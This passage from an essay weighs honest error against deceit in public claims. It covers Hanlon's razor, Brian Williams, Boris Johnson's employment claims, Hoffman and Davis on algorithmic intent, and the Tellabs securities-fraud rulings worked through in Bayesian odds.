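Few public cases suit the razor as well as the case of Brian Williams, who presented the evening news on the American network NBC. In January 2015 he said on air that a helicopter carrying him in Iraq in 2003 had come under fire. Soldiers who had been on the flight contradicted him. He apologised for "a mistake in recalling the events of 12 years ago", a statement that the public radio station WFDD later replayed. NBC suspended him for six months.

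Brookings' *Did Brian Williams lie?*, written as his suspension began, argues that he probably did not. Faulty memory is enough to explain his error, because people rebuild their memories each time they tell a story. In one experiment, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave higher estimates than those whose question said "bumped into". A week later, some of the "smashed" group remembered broken glass that was not in the film.

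Williams's accounts changed gradually. In the first, he watched from safety while another helicopter was attacked. In a later version, small-arms fire hit his own helicopter, and in the last one a rocket-propelled grenade hit it too. A man who said he had piloted the helicopter backed up the claim of small-arms fire and then withdrew his support, although he had nothing to gain by inventing it. Brookings offers a similar explanation for Hillary Clinton's false story of landing in Bosnia under sniper fire. Before the plane landed, an official had briefed the passengers at length on what to do if snipers fired.

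The argument that Williams had no sensible motive is weaker. The reasoning is that he must have known records would expose him, so a lie would not have been worth the risk. But he had told inflated versions for years before the trouble came, and someone who has got away with a story tends to expect to get away with it again. Brookings also mixes two standards of proof. Nobody proved deceit beyond reasonable doubt, which matters for deciding whether to punish him but doesn't settle which explanation is more probable.

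Later evidence made the memory explanation harder to accept. NBC's investigators found 11 occasions on which Williams had embellished his reporting exploits, a person familiar with the inquiry said in HeraldNet's *NBC: Brian Williams embellished 11 times*. The network never released the full report, which covered more than ten years, according to CNN's *NBC's Brian Williams investigation* (2015). It said publicly, in Comcast's *Lester Holt Named Anchor of NBC Nightly News*, that he made the inaccurate statements mostly on late-night programmes and at public appearances, usually years after the events. The delay is consistent with a failing memory, but the settings are also consistent with embellishing to entertain, because a talk-show host wants a good anecdote and nobody checks it. The errors flattered him, but that is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because people rarely complain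 when a reporter understates the danger he was in.

*Brian Williams admits, ‘I told stories that were wrong’* (Begley and Fitzpatrick, 2015) notes that in an interview that June, Williams kept using the word "ego" and would not say "lies". Ego could have distorted his memory or tempted him to embellish knowingly. Either way, it is a moral defect on the broad reading of malice, and Brookings itself allows that a desire for celebrity may have shaped his memories. So the best case for the razor probably involves both error and a moral defect.

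### Doubts about the presumption

Ballantyne and Ditto reject the general claim that stupidity is more common than malice in conflicts, partly because some cases involve both. Their example is Richard Nixon, whose aides broke into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for dirt on Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. That was both corrupt and foolish. They add that some people err mainly from badness, as Pol Pot did, and that in many disagreements one side isn't mistaken at all. The last point does little against the claim, because the razor concerns errors and a person who is right has made none. The first two show that the claim has exceptions. Nobody has measured whether errors outnumber deceptions in any particular kind of dispute. *Malevolence and Misunderstanding*, a post on the blog Bet On It, offers a guess for private life, that most readers have lost at least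 five times as many friends to misunderstanding as to malice, which may well be right about friends.

The rule also assumes that the observer is right and only has to explain why the other person is wrong. If he has misread the railway timetable himself, the rule leads him to forgive the minister for a mistake she did not make, and he comes away feeling generous and more sure of himself. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest a second rule, which is to examine your own competence before explaining anyone's error. In public cases, the five-step check on a speaker's words covers much of this examination.

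The search for innocent explanations is also limited by what the observer can think of. People form beliefs by routes that others don't see, which Ballantyne and Ditto call a "method blind spot". Someone who tries and fails to imagine how the minister could have been mistaken may conclude that she lied, when the real cause was a spreadsheet error three levels below her. Applying the razor then leads to a false accusation, which seems careful because the accuser first looked for an innocent explanation.

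### When the speaker has advisers

People who mean harm can exploit anyone known to follow the razor by looking confused. Ballantyne and Ditto sum up the resulting advice to wrongdoers as "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." Hoffman similarly complains that people who wait for unambiguous evidence before defending themselves will meet more of the behaviour they are waiting to prove.

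The danger of mistaking deceit for error grows with the speaker's power and the quality of her advice. A neighbour who wants to look confused has to pretend, but a minister's staff can create evidence of her confusion by giving her the awkward figures orally or sending the report to a deputy. She can then truthfully say that nobody showed her the report. Lawyers can also word her claims so that they have an innocent reading. An observer who looks for ignorance or error, as the razor requires, then finds the evidence her staff and lawyers prepared.

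Advisers also make some innocent explanations less probable. Ramesh Ponnuru proposed a political corollary to the razor, which Econlib (2016) quotes approvingly: "Never attribute to strategy what can be explained by emotion." This is a good guide to an angry answer at the end of a long interview but a poor one to a written statement that a press officer drafted, a lawyer cleared and the speaker approved, because someone could have caught a slip at each stage. Large organisations still make stupid mistakes. In *Hanlon’s razor and corporations*, Cook (2011) thinks many accusations against companies like Apple and Google are really frustration with incompetence, and he quotes Grey's law, that sufficiently advanced incompetence can't be told apart from malice. If that were strictly true, no evidence could change an observer's initial view of which one was at work.

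The earlier table counts every error equally, but a minister's deception can mislead a whole parliament if it is missed, while her press office will at least answer a false accusation. If a missed deception does three times as much harm as a wrongful accusation, the razor performs slightly worse even when 80 of every 100 claims are honest mistakes, with 38 units of harm against 36 without it. In a quarrel between friends, a wrongful accusation could easily be the worse error, since it can end the friendship.

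### What the presumption still achieves

Ballantyne and Ditto conclude that no rule that automatically raises or lowers our suspicion of malice is adequate. They contrast Biden's policy with a mock guide to swimming with sharks, which advises treating every unidentified fish as a shark. Never suspecting malice invites abuse, but always suspecting it makes cooperation impossible. They compare the razor to a scalpel, useful to someone who can already tell error from malice.

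The presumption of error is still useful as a rule about what to check first. Before accusing the minister of lying, a reporter should ask what she would have had to be told, or not told, for her statement to be an honest mistake, and then find out whether that happened. The reporter then knows which documents to request, such as the briefing and the record of who received it. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the accuser, which is reasonable when an accusation is harmful to the person accused and hard to take back. The burden should be lighter for a prepared statement than for an unscripted remark, and it should fall as convenient mistakes accumulate, because judging each one in isolation can excuse the same speaker indefinitely.

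The rule gives no reason to believe the minister's next claim or to excuse her last one. An observer who accepts that she never read the report can still call her negligent and ask her to correct the record. A prompt correction makes honest error more probable, but if she repeats the claim after officials have shown her the figures, ignorance of them no longer explains it.

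## The second view: infer the aim from what the statements achieve

The presumption of error is hard to defend when a speaker repeats a convenient mistake after being corrected. Hoffman and Davis would instead infer a speaker's aim from what the statements reliably do to their audience.

### Saying whatever works

Hoffman wrote his 2017 essay in reply to Soares's post on assuming positive intent. He thinks there is a large middle ground between wanting to mislead people and misleading them by accident, where people follow incentives that reward distortion. His example is a company that A/B tests its advertisements, showing different versions to different customers and keeping the one that sells more. If the company does this repeatedly without asking why the winning version works, it ends up saying whatever brings in customers, true or false, even though nobody there decided to lie.

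Suppose a vitamin company drafts 20 claims, only 5 of them true, then tests them and keeps the one that sells best. If truth makes no difference to sales, the chance that the winning claim is false is 75%. The chance is higher if false claims sell better because they can promise more. A company that drafted only true claims would never print a falsehood this way, although the test would still favour true claims that customers misread. A minister's press office does much the same when it tries out phrases on focus groups and keeps the most reassuring one.

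On this account, truthfulness is a constraint that somebody has to impose. Hoffman therefore treats "she honestly meant to inform people" as a claim that needs evidence, whereas Hanlon's razor treats it as the starting assumption. He had been criticising charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and their staff would assure him that they had never met in secret and decided to lie. He thought this was irrelevant, because anyone can read an organisation's public statements, and if they tend to distort, he infers that its incentives reward distortion.

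The argument suits organisations particularly well, because a press release may pass through ten people and reflect no one person's beliefs. Its weak step is inferring an incentive from a distortion, since a whole office can share an honest misconception.

### Algorithmic intent

Davis built a general account of intent on similar ideas in his 2020 essay. He starts with consciousness, which nobody can observe in another person. But people talk about being conscious, and something must cause that talk, so whatever consciousness turns out to be, it must be among the causes. Davis reasons the same way about intent. Some behaviour is optimised, meaning that it keeps producing outcomes that rank high on some recognisable scale of preference, which doesn't happen by coincidence. Whatever intent is, it must be among the causes of optimised behaviour.

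Davis gives two signs of such behaviour. First, it is easier to predict by assuming a goal than by working through the mechanism behind it. Second, it recovers from disturbance, an idea he takes from the writer Alex Flint. If a woman takes a break from alphabetising a bookshelf and someone scrambles it, she will sort the books again when she comes back.

Neither sign depends on what the person is aware of. From the outside, a hidden motive is a goal that predicts someone's behaviour better than the goal they profess, so a person can have one without knowing it, even if that sounds like a contradiction from the inside. Davis takes this idea from the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson and Kevin Simler argue that people hide many of their motives even from themselves. One of their examples is grooming among primates. Hygiene alone doesn't easily explain why primates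 groom for longer than they need to, or why species that live in larger groups groom more while species with more fur do not. These patterns make sense if grooming builds trust between allies as well as removing parasites.

Two of Davis's human examples are closer to public life. A father who means to talk calmly with his teenage son "loses control" and threatens him, but he tends to lose control just when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants. A player who exploited a loophole in an online game sincerely protested that nobody could have known it was forbidden. The player remembered only later having told teammates to keep it from the administrators.

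Davis calls what these people have "algorithmic intent", to avoid implying that they consciously planned anything. Algorithmic deception means sending signals that were selected because they leave the receiver with less accurate beliefs, and fraud is deception that also moves resources to the sender. A predatory firefly that copies another species' mating signal to attract prey counts as deceptive. So does a company that filters a language model's output for whichever advertisement sells best, even if no human meant to deceive anyone.

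### One aim or many mishaps

This argument also relies on parsimony, but it leads away from Hanlon's razor. Davis wants the description that conveys his observations in the shortest message. Suppose the transport minister's department has announced opening dates for eight sections of the new signalling, and every date was too early. If we apply Hanlon's razor to each error separately, we can find an adequate innocent explanation for each, such as a wet winter or a bankrupt supplier. But the result is a list of eight mishaps, which doesn't help us predict the ninth date. "The department announces whatever date parliament wants to hear" explains all eight errors and predicts that the ninth date will also be too early.

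Another short explanation is that the department uses a planning formula that leaves no time for delays, which would also produce eight early dates without anyone intending them. To tell the explanations apart, an observer can check whether the errors still favour the department when its interests change. If it exaggerates the same delays when asking the Treasury for more money, a faulty formula can't explain both errors. How much a run of one-sided errors should raise the odds of deceit can be calculated, and the result bears on whether the simpler account of a motive is more likely to be true.

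### Errors that survive correction

Davis contrasts the father's threats with a slip in arithmetic. Someone adding 143 and 28 forgets to carry the one and gets 161 instead of 171. He has no reason to want 161, so knowing what he wants would not help anyone predict the mistake. If a friend points out the missing one, he says "Oops" and corrects it. So an observer can ask whether a false public claim favours the speaker and whether the speaker keeps making it after being corrected.

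From November 2021 Boris Johnson, by then prime minister, told parliament that more people were in work than before the pandemic. The number of employees on payrolls had risen by more than 400,000, but self-employment had fallen by more, so total employment was about half a million lower. The Labour MP Stephen Timms (2022) counted twelve such statements in the House of Commons in *Written evidence submitted by the Rt Hon Sir Stephen Timms MP*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, which first challenged the claim, gives the dates of its letters to his office in its *Timeline of economic bad information*.

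| Correction | What Johnson said next |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2021: Full Fact asks his office to correct the record | 15 December: "500,000 more people in work than there were when the pandemic began" |
| 1 February 2022: the statistics regulator writes to Downing Street | 2 February: "There are more people in work now than before the pandemic began" |
| 24 February: the chair of the UK Statistics Authority writes to him | 30 March: tells a committee of MPs that he accepts the correction |
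| 30 March: his own acceptance | 20 April: "more people in work than there were before the pandemic" |
| 26 April: he writes that he agrees with Timms about overall employment | 27 April: "500,000 more people in paid employment now" |

The error recurred, and it always favoured the government. Timms concluded that Johnson had given answers he knew to be untrue. The phrase "paid employment" in the last row can be read more charitably, since a listener might take it to mean payroll jobs, but the 20 April statement cannot.

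Some details don't fit a deliberate lie very well. On 18 January Johnson tweeted the accurate version, about payrolls, and made the false claim on Sky News the same day. According to Full Fact, he gave both versions in parliament the next day and again on 20 April. A careful liar would hardly put the two side by side. Johnson seems more like someone who had a favourite line and did not much mind which wording came out, which is closer to Frankfurt's bullshit. By 11 February Full Fact had found several other ministers and MPs making the same false claim. If they took it from a common briefing, that would fit Hoffman's argument well, because a line that sounded good would have spread through a government without anyone checking whether it was true.

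Even a simple arithmetic error can persist after correction. In August 2025 President Donald Trump said he had cut drug prices by up to 1,500%, and infonews.ca's *FACT FOCUS* explained that a cut of more than 100% would mean paying people to take medicine. Daniel Dale of CNN reported the following April that both the claims and the fact-checks had continued. That month the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a Senate committee that there were "two ways of calculating percentages", and that cutting a $600 drug to $10 was a 600% reduction. *Fact-checking RFK Jr.'s claim there's more than one way to calculate* (Jacobson, 2026) gives the right answer as 98.3%, the $590 saved divided by the original $600.

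Kennedy tried again the next day with a drug that goes from $100 to $600 and back, calling this a 600% rise and a 600% saving. If he was measuring each cut against the lower price, his first example comes to 5,900% and his second to 500%, not the figures he gave. He probably had the number first and looked for a method afterwards. Trump also defended the figures. The Daily Beast's *RFK Jr. Leaps to Trump's Rescue With Bonkers MAGA Math* quotes him as saying he had taken "a lot of heat" for them and sometimes says 50 or 60 percent instead.

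This claim persists for some reason other than arithmetic, but the test doesn't show what that reason is. Kennedy may have wanted the public to believe in enormous savings, or he may only have wanted to avoid saying that the president was wrong.

### The speaker who still believes it

A sincere believer resists correction too. If the transport minister thinks that the newspaper correcting her is hostile and badly informed, she will repeat her claim with a clear conscience. In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Davis says that a merely biased person will often give way to a strong enough counterargument, while a conscious liar will keep lying, and tell more lies to cover the first, until someone exposes him to an audience with power over him. That is plausible when the liar has a cover-up to protect. But anyone who has argued with a convinced conspiracy theorist will doubt that biased people usually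 give way first, and a liar with little at stake may drop a claim as soon as it stops working.

The correction test therefore identifies innocent slips much better than it separates motivated belief from lying. Johnson sounded sincere when he defended himself to the committee on 30 March, saying, "My overall picture, I think, is right." He said forecasters had feared 12% unemployment and it had not happened. He may well have thought the labour market was in good shape and the difference between payrolls and employment was a detail.

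This defence is weaker because he had accepted the correction a moment earlier. A speaker who disputes a correction may still believe the claim, but one who accepts it and then repeats the claim must have forgotten the correction, not cared, or known the claim was false. Observers should also check whether the correction reached the speaker. The day after the chair of the statistics authority wrote to Johnson, a newspaper quoted his deputy spokesman as saying that he hadn't seen that "specific letter".

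### Is most disagreement in bad faith?

*Assume Bad Faith* extends the argument from public claims to ordinary disputes. Davis takes bad faith to mean that a person's apparent reasons differ from their real ones. A soldier who waves a white flag and then fires acts in bad faith, but a uniformed soldier who openly shoots at the enemy does not. Since Davis thinks hidden motives are everywhere, he expects most people to be in bad faith much of the time.

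Davis's evidence is that honest disagreements end quickly. If one friend remembers that a concert is on Thursday, and the other has just checked the website and says Friday, the first changes her mind at once. Most disputes that people care about do not go like this, so Davis infers that the parties want something besides the right answer. He imagines a factory owner and an environmental campaigner arguing before a regulator about whether a gas harms birds. The owner wants to build on a wetland and the campaigner wants to stop him. They argue about birds only because the regulator's job is to protect birds.

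One reviewer of the essay pointed out that honest people can also disagree for a long time because they started from different assumptions. The supporter and the columnist gave the minister's leaked report the same weight but ended far apart for this reason, so a hidden motive isn't needed to explain their disagreement.

Others object to the definition. In ordinary use, bad faith means intentionally misrepresenting one's beliefs or intentions, and Davis's own examples of a false surrender and a prosecutor who knows her case is false both involve intent. If unconscious bias counted as bad faith, the familiar idea of a "good-faith mistake" would nearly disappear. Negotiators can also bargain in good faith while trying to get the best deal for themselves, as long as they do it without deceit. The objection seems right about what the words mean, but Davis's more useful advice still holds. He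 suggests either answering the argument and leaving motives alone, or naming the specific motive one suspects so that the other person can dispute it.

### How far "intent" can stretch

Alexander Gordon-Brown made a similar complaint in a comment on Hoffman's essay. He wrote that people need words for deliberate deceit, such as when an insurance salesman sells a policy he knows the customer doesn't need. He argued that widening "bad intent" to cover unplanned distortion attaches the same blame to it without justification. Hoffman partly conceded, saying he regretted using a single scale from good faith to bad. He also said that public standards have to be standards of conduct because self-deception is so common. Soares later carried this idea much further in *enemies vs malefactors*.

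A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Hoffman's essay suggested dividing intent into cooperative, defective and hostile. The marketer who finds a false slogan by testing is defective in this scheme, because he has stopped cooperating with his customers but doesn't wish them harm. Another essay, *On Lies and Liars*, keeps the word "liar" and applies it to anyone who predictably makes others more wrong, whether or not their sentences are technically true. By that standard a sincere crank with a large audience is a liar, though few listeners would expect the word to include him.

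A reader of Davis's essay asked whether, under his definition, a pale man "intends" to get more vitamin D, since pale skin helps people make it in weak sunlight. Another reader replied with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, which predicts a thing from what it is built to do, and the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics. On this reply, algorithmic intent exists only where assuming a goal predicts behaviour substantially better than the other two stances. The man's genes already account for his skin, so assuming he wants vitamin D doesn't improve the prediction.

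This limit excludes evolved traits, but it is less help with governments. Outsiders rarely know how a department produces its dates, so assuming a goal is often their best way to predict the next one. If the department then publishes its planning formula and the formula accounts for every date, the design stance is enough to predict the dates, with no need to assume an aim. An inference to algorithmic intent should therefore be easy to withdraw when documents appear.

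Scott Alexander criticises a related slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025). Systems have many effects, and people who use the slogan tend to pick the one they like least and call it the purpose. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but that isn't why the city runs them. A system can also fail at its real purpose. Iran's intelligence agency keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, yet people who assume it is trying to will predict its behaviour better than people who don't. Alexander does accept that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, a hidden purpose is worth considering, along with the possibility that the problem is hard.

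Davis's sign of recovery from disturbance answers part of this, because it concerns what people do when they miss a result. An agency that hunts for spies after every infiltration shows its aim by how it responds to failure. A single misleading statement can't show that much, because the speaker hasn't had to get around an obstacle.

### The accuser's aims

Davis admits that letting people attribute unconscious motives to each other will probably lead to bitter accusations that are hard to disprove. He imagines someone who shouts "Liar!" and, when told that the accused believes his own words, explains that he only meant an algorithmic liar. Davis replies, perhaps not entirely seriously, that a truth-seeker may consider only which description is shortest. Readers objected that people choose definitions for many reasons, including how often others will misunderstand a definition.

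Accusations of bad faith are easy to make, which is a problem even for someone who cares only about accuracy. A commenter on Hoffman's essay observed that they are attractive because they persuade people on very little evidence. He asked whether Hoffman had met the standard of evidence he demanded of others, and Hoffman answered, "Nope! Good point."

Accusers also have a public record, so the same test applies to them. If a columnist only ever accuses the other party, and never withdraws an accusation when a document clears the accused, his errors favour him and persist after correction. By Davis's reasoning, his accusations serve some purpose other than informing readers. Timms was an opposition MP and stood to gain from embarrassing Johnson, but his evidence holds up better than the columnist's because he quotes Johnson's defence and gives the official employment figures beside the claims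 so that readers can check them.

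## The third view: compare the rival explanations on all the evidence

Under the third view, an observer lists the possible explanations for a claim, judges how well each fits everything known about the case, and only then decides how far to believe any of them. Hanlon's razor, by contrast, favours the speaker from the start, and Davis's test for algorithmic intent can count against a speaker who sincerely believed every word. American judges have had to turn the third view into a working rule because investors who sue a company for fraud must show what its executives had in mind. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* (2007).

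Investors have to show scienter, which the Court defines as a mental state embracing "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Lower courts also count recklessness, which they commonly describe as ignoring a danger so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. The transport minister had scienter if she lied about her railway programme, but probably not if she merely failed to read the report in her papers.

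### Notebaert's good news

Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks and sold it mainly to telephone companies. More than half its sales came from a switching system called the TITAN 5500, and it was launching a successor, the TITAN 6500. From 11 December 2000 the company and its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, told investors that the new system was available, that customers wanted it, and that the old one was "still going strong". On 19 June 2001 Tellabs cut its revenue forecast and disclosed that demand for the 5500 had dropped significantly. The next day its shares fell to $15.87, after trading as high as $67 during those six months.

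Shareholders sued, alleging that Notebaert had known the truth all along. A district judge dismissed the suit because their complaint was not specific enough. They refiled with details from 27 confidential sources, some of whom described channel stuffing, which here meant sending customers equipment they had not ordered so that sales looked healthy. This time the judge agreed that the shareholders had described misleading statements, but dismissed the suit again because they had given too little reason to think Notebaert knew the truth.

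Under a 1995 statute, such a complaint must set out facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, but Congress never defined the phrase. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the suit, reasoning that a reasonable person could infer intent from the alleged facts. The Supreme Court thought this test too weak, since an inference can be reasonable and still be less convincing than an innocent explanation.

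### What the Court told judges to do

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six of the nine justices, told judges to accept the alleged facts as true for the time being and to consider them together, rather than ask whether each one shows intent by itself. Judges must also weigh innocent explanations against guilty ones, because the strength of an inference depends on what else could explain the same facts. A suit can proceed only if a reasonable person would find the inference of scienter cogent and "at least as compelling as any opposing inference".

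The second instruction matters more than it may seem to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge starts with odds of 1:4 for deception against honest error, and hears three unrelated facts about the executive, each twice as probable under deception as under honest error. Each fact alone raises the odds only to 1:2, so a judge who tests them separately will find all three inadequate. Together they raise the odds to 2:1.

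Tellabs argued that Notebaert had no motive, since nobody alleged that he had sold shares during the period. Ginsburg accepted that personal gain can weigh heavily in favour of scienter, but she held that a complaint can succeed without alleging it. She also said that vague or incomplete allegations count against the plaintiffs.

### The stolen jade falcon

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the appeals court had used the wrong test but thought Ginsburg's was still too weak. He imagined a jade falcon stolen from a room that only A and B could enter. He argued that nobody would say there was a strong inference that B was the thief, although B was as likely as A to be guilty. To infer something is to believe it, and an observer who knows only this cannot strongly believe that B did it. Scalia would have required scienter to be more plausible than innocence.

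Ginsburg answered that the police and the falcon's owner would find the inference about B quite strong, and certainly strong enough to justify further investigation. The two justices were partly discussing different decisions. Even odds are enough to justify searching B's house, but far too low to justify announcing that B is a thief. The legal test is closer to the decision to search, because a suit that survives it moves on to discovery, when the company must hand over documents. At trial the shareholders still have to prove that scienter is more likely than not.

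Justice Samuel Alito sided with Scalia on the falcon, though he doubted that the difference between the two tests would matter in practice, and Scalia himself asked how often two inferences are exactly equal. Alito also objected to considering vague allegations when assessing state of mind. He thought a judge should ignore them, whereas Ginsburg would give them less weight. Ginsburg seems right about the probabilities, because a vague report is still some evidence. Alito worried that lawyers would pad a complaint with vague claims to get past the judge.

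Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, would have asked whether the facts gave probable cause, the standard American police must meet to get a search warrant. He thought judges could often recognise a strong inference without weighing alternatives. His example was a known drug dealer who leaves a building with a suspicious package just after a confirmed sale there. But that inference is strong only because the innocent explanations are weak. If the man also lived in the building, he would have an ordinary reason for leaving it, and a judge who considered that would be making the comparison Stevens wanted to avoid.

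### Posner's answer

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit, where Judge Richard Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc*, compared the rival explanations and again let the suit proceed. On these facts, the stricter test gave the same result as the weak one. Most media commentators had seen the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling as a win for companies, but the legal blogger Kevin LaCroix, in *Tellabs 7th Circuit Redux*, had called it more of a draw.

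Posner compared deception or recklessness with one main rival explanation, that executives had carelessly repeated false information from below. He accepted that this can happen. A clerk might accidentally overstate the company's earnings, or an embezzling employee might hide the losses, and managers might then publish the wrong figure in good faith. But he thought such an error "exceedingly unlikely" at Tellabs, because the 5500 and 6500 were its most important products, as Windows XP and Vista were at Microsoft. He found it conceivable, but very hard to believe, that the chief executive knew nothing of their troubles and was passing on other people's lies.

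He dealt with smaller innocent explanations the same way. "Available" might have been company jargon for "ready to order", which investors misunderstood as "ready to ship". That could explain that word, but not the statements that customers were embracing the 6500 and that Tellabs was shipping everything it could build.

Tellabs repeated that nobody had a motive, because the company admitted the truth within months and Notebaert made no money from the delay. Posner replied that this confused expected benefits with realised ones. Notebaert may have hoped that sales would recover before anyone noticed. An employee who embezzles money and bets it at the racetrack, meaning to repay it from his winnings, has a motive even if his horse loses.

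The reply shows that a deceiver might have gained nothing, but the absence of gain is still relevant. If selling shares would have been evidence of deception, then not selling them has to be some evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 55 of every 100 deceiving executives sell shares while the price is high, and only 10 of every 100 honest ones do. A sale is then 5.5 times as probable under deception as under honesty. Not selling is half as probable under deception, because 45 of every 100 deceivers don't sell, compared with 90 of every 100 honest executives. Not selling therefore halves the odds of deception, but those odds can still be high if the other evidence is strong.

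### The case in odds

Posner used no numbers, but his argument fits the odds form of Bayes' rule. The figures in this table are invented and compare only two explanations, that Notebaert deceived investors and that his staff had misinformed him.

| Fact | How many times as probable under deception | Odds of deception afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1:4 | 20% |
| Reports of weak demand kept reaching the company's managers | 6 | 1.5:1 | 60% |
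| He made no personal gain | 1/2 | 0.75:1 | 43% |
| The statements concerned the company's main product | 3 | 2.25:1 | 69% |

Writing the argument out like this separates two points that Posner didn't distinguish. The product's importance is evidence about what Notebaert knew, while the missing gain is evidence about what he wanted. The case depends heavily on the product's importance, since without the last row of the table, deception is less likely than not.

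### Overlapping evidence

The final figure of 69% is too high, because the table counts part of the evidence twice. The product's importance matters because a chief executive hears a lot about his main product, so his staff could hardly have kept the bad news from him. But the reports of weak demand already count as evidence that the bad news reached the top. Once those reports are counted, the importance of the 5500 adds much less evidence.

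Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. The ratio for the second fact should compare how probable that fact is under each explanation, given the first fact. An observer who has already counted the reports might give the product's importance a ratio of 1.2, perhaps because an executive reads bad news about his main product more carefully. The total ratio is then 6 × 1/2 × 1.2, or 3.6, the odds are 0.9:1, and the probability of deception falls to 47%.

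Overlap among witnesses can distort the result far more. If each of 27 sources independently doubled the odds of deception over honest error, together they would multiply those odds by 2^27, or about 134 million. If all 27 were repeating one rumour, together they would only roughly double them. Real sources fall somewhere in between, so an observer has to find out who heard what from whom. When a newspaper cites "nine officials" without saying whether they attended the same meeting, readers can't tell how independent the nine accounts are.

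Second-hand evidence should also count for less. In an earlier case that relied on three former employees and two consultants, Posner's court suggested discounting anonymous sources steeply. Posner trusted the sources against Tellabs more because he counted 26 of them, their jobs put them in a position to know, and several corroborated each other.

The discount can cut the ratio of 6 for the reports to about 2.2. Suppose the reports exist in 90 of 100 deceptions and 15 of 100 honest errors, which gives the ratio of 6. Suppose also that the observer hasn't seen the reports and has only a source's claim that they exist, and that such a source would make this claim in 90% of cases where they exist and 30% of cases where they don't. The observer would then hear the claim in 84 of 100 deceptions and 39 of 100 honest errors, a ratio of about 2.2. A newspaper reader should apply this discount, but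 a judge at the first stage of a lawsuit doesn't, because the judge must accept the alleged facts.

### The leading explanation can still be false

Suppose an observer, after weighing all the evidence, gives a 40% probability to deception, 30% to bad information from staff and 30% to sincere optimism. Deception is the most likely explanation, but it is probably false, because there is a 60% chance that one of the innocent explanations is right. A reporter who wrote "he lied" whenever deception led with a 40% probability would be wrong six times in ten.

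The Supreme Court's wording leaves room for this mistake. Ginsburg asked whether scienter was at least as likely as "any plausible opposing inference". A judge could compare scienter with each rival separately, and a complaint with these odds would then pass. Alito and Posner both read the test as comparing scienter with its absence, so a 40% chance of scienter would lose to a 60% chance of its absence. The same problem arises in Scalia's example of the stolen falcon if a third person has access to the room, because each suspect is then as likely as any other to be the thief, but each is probably innocent.

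Comparing explanations one at a time also lets an accuser strengthen his case by splitting up the defence. If honest error has a probability of 60% and deception 40%, he can divide honest error into a misread email, a faulty spreadsheet and an overconfident deputy at 20% each, then claim that deception is twice as likely as any other explanation. A defender can do the same by separating lies told to protect the share price from lies told to protect a job. The remedy is to add up the probabilities on each side before comparing them.

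Posner's requirement that an inference be cogent as well as comparatively likely closes part of this gap. He imagined a man who wakes with a pain in his abdomen soon after an operation. Many other things could have caused the pain, so blaming the operation would not be cogent. Suppose a doctor's tests then rule out everything except the operation and an ulcer, and she is 99% sure it was the operation. The inference is now cogent because no likely alternative remains. Similarly, if an observer who put deception at 40% and two other explanations at 30% each could rule out one of them, bad information from staff, the probability of deception would rise to 57%.

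### What the documents showed about Tellabs

Most accusations of this kind end without anyone outside the company seeing its records. Tellabs is a more useful case because two judges later examined the evidence in detail.

In *Brieger v. Tellabs, Inc.* (2009), Judge Matthew Kennelly tried a companion suit by employees whose retirement accounts held Tellabs shares. After eight days of evidence, he found that the executives had made no material misrepresentations. Their predictions were wrong but matched the backlog of orders, the internal forecasts and what customers were saying at the time. Tellabs had announced an agreement with the telephone company Sprint, worth more than $100 million, before anyone signed a contract. Sprint had approved the press release, and it later bought more than $100 million of the new system over several years.

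In the shareholders' case, *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs, Inc.*, Judge Amy St. Eve (2010) had to decide which claims had enough evidence to go to a jury. She found no evidence that Tellabs had shipped equipment that customers had not ordered, so that part of the case failed. A former employee testified that the company used channel stuffing as a strategy, but he had no connection to the account of Verizon, the customer in question, and no personal knowledge of employees writing its orders. Stevens had called the channel-stuffing allegations particularly persuasive in his dissent, where the rules required him to take them as true.

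The records also showed that Notebaert received weekly reports comparing sales so far in the quarter with the average for earlier years, and that for eleven weeks in early 2001 the 5500 was behind. On 19 February he told the company's chairman, Michael Birck, that sales of the 5500 had been very slow. But customers tended to place many of their orders in the last weeks of a quarter, and in March the head of forecasting, Christine Pfefferle, told Notebaert that the sales teams' information still pointed to at least 30% growth for the year. St. Eve found no suggestion that anyone had told Pfefferle what to conclude.

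Posner was therefore right that Notebaert had not been kept in the dark. But his comparison left out the possibility that Notebaert knew about the slow weeks and believed the forecast that sales would catch up. The ratios of 6 for the reports and 1.2 for the product's importance don't distinguish that explanation from deception, because a sincere optimist would have seen the same reports about the same product. Suppose the starting odds of deception, misinformation and optimism are 1:4:2, and that the optimist, like the misinformed executive, is twice as likely as a deceiver to make no personal gain. The final odds are then 3.6:4:14.4, which gives optimism a probability of about 65% and deception about 16%.

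A speaker who believes a forecast can still be liable for what he says about the present. Posner noted that "still going strong" describes present sales as well as predicting future ones, just as the minister's "on schedule" describes where the programme is and suggests when it will finish. A false prediction is fraud only if the speaker knew it was false, while recklessness is enough for a false statement about the present. St. Eve accordingly threw out the claims about growth forecasts but left two statements for a jury. One was "still going strong", Notebaert and Birck's answer in an annual report to a question about whether the 5500 had peaked. In the other, Brian Jackman, a senior executive, told an analyst that Tellabs was seeing no weakness in the product. The complaint had wrongly attributed Jackman's answer to Notebaert, and Posner had repeated the mistake.

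No jury heard either claim. Palmer (2011), in *Tellabs Strikes $7.4M Deal In Securities Action*, reported a preliminary settlement that April. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so we can infer little about Notebaert's state of mind from the payment.

### How later courts have used the test

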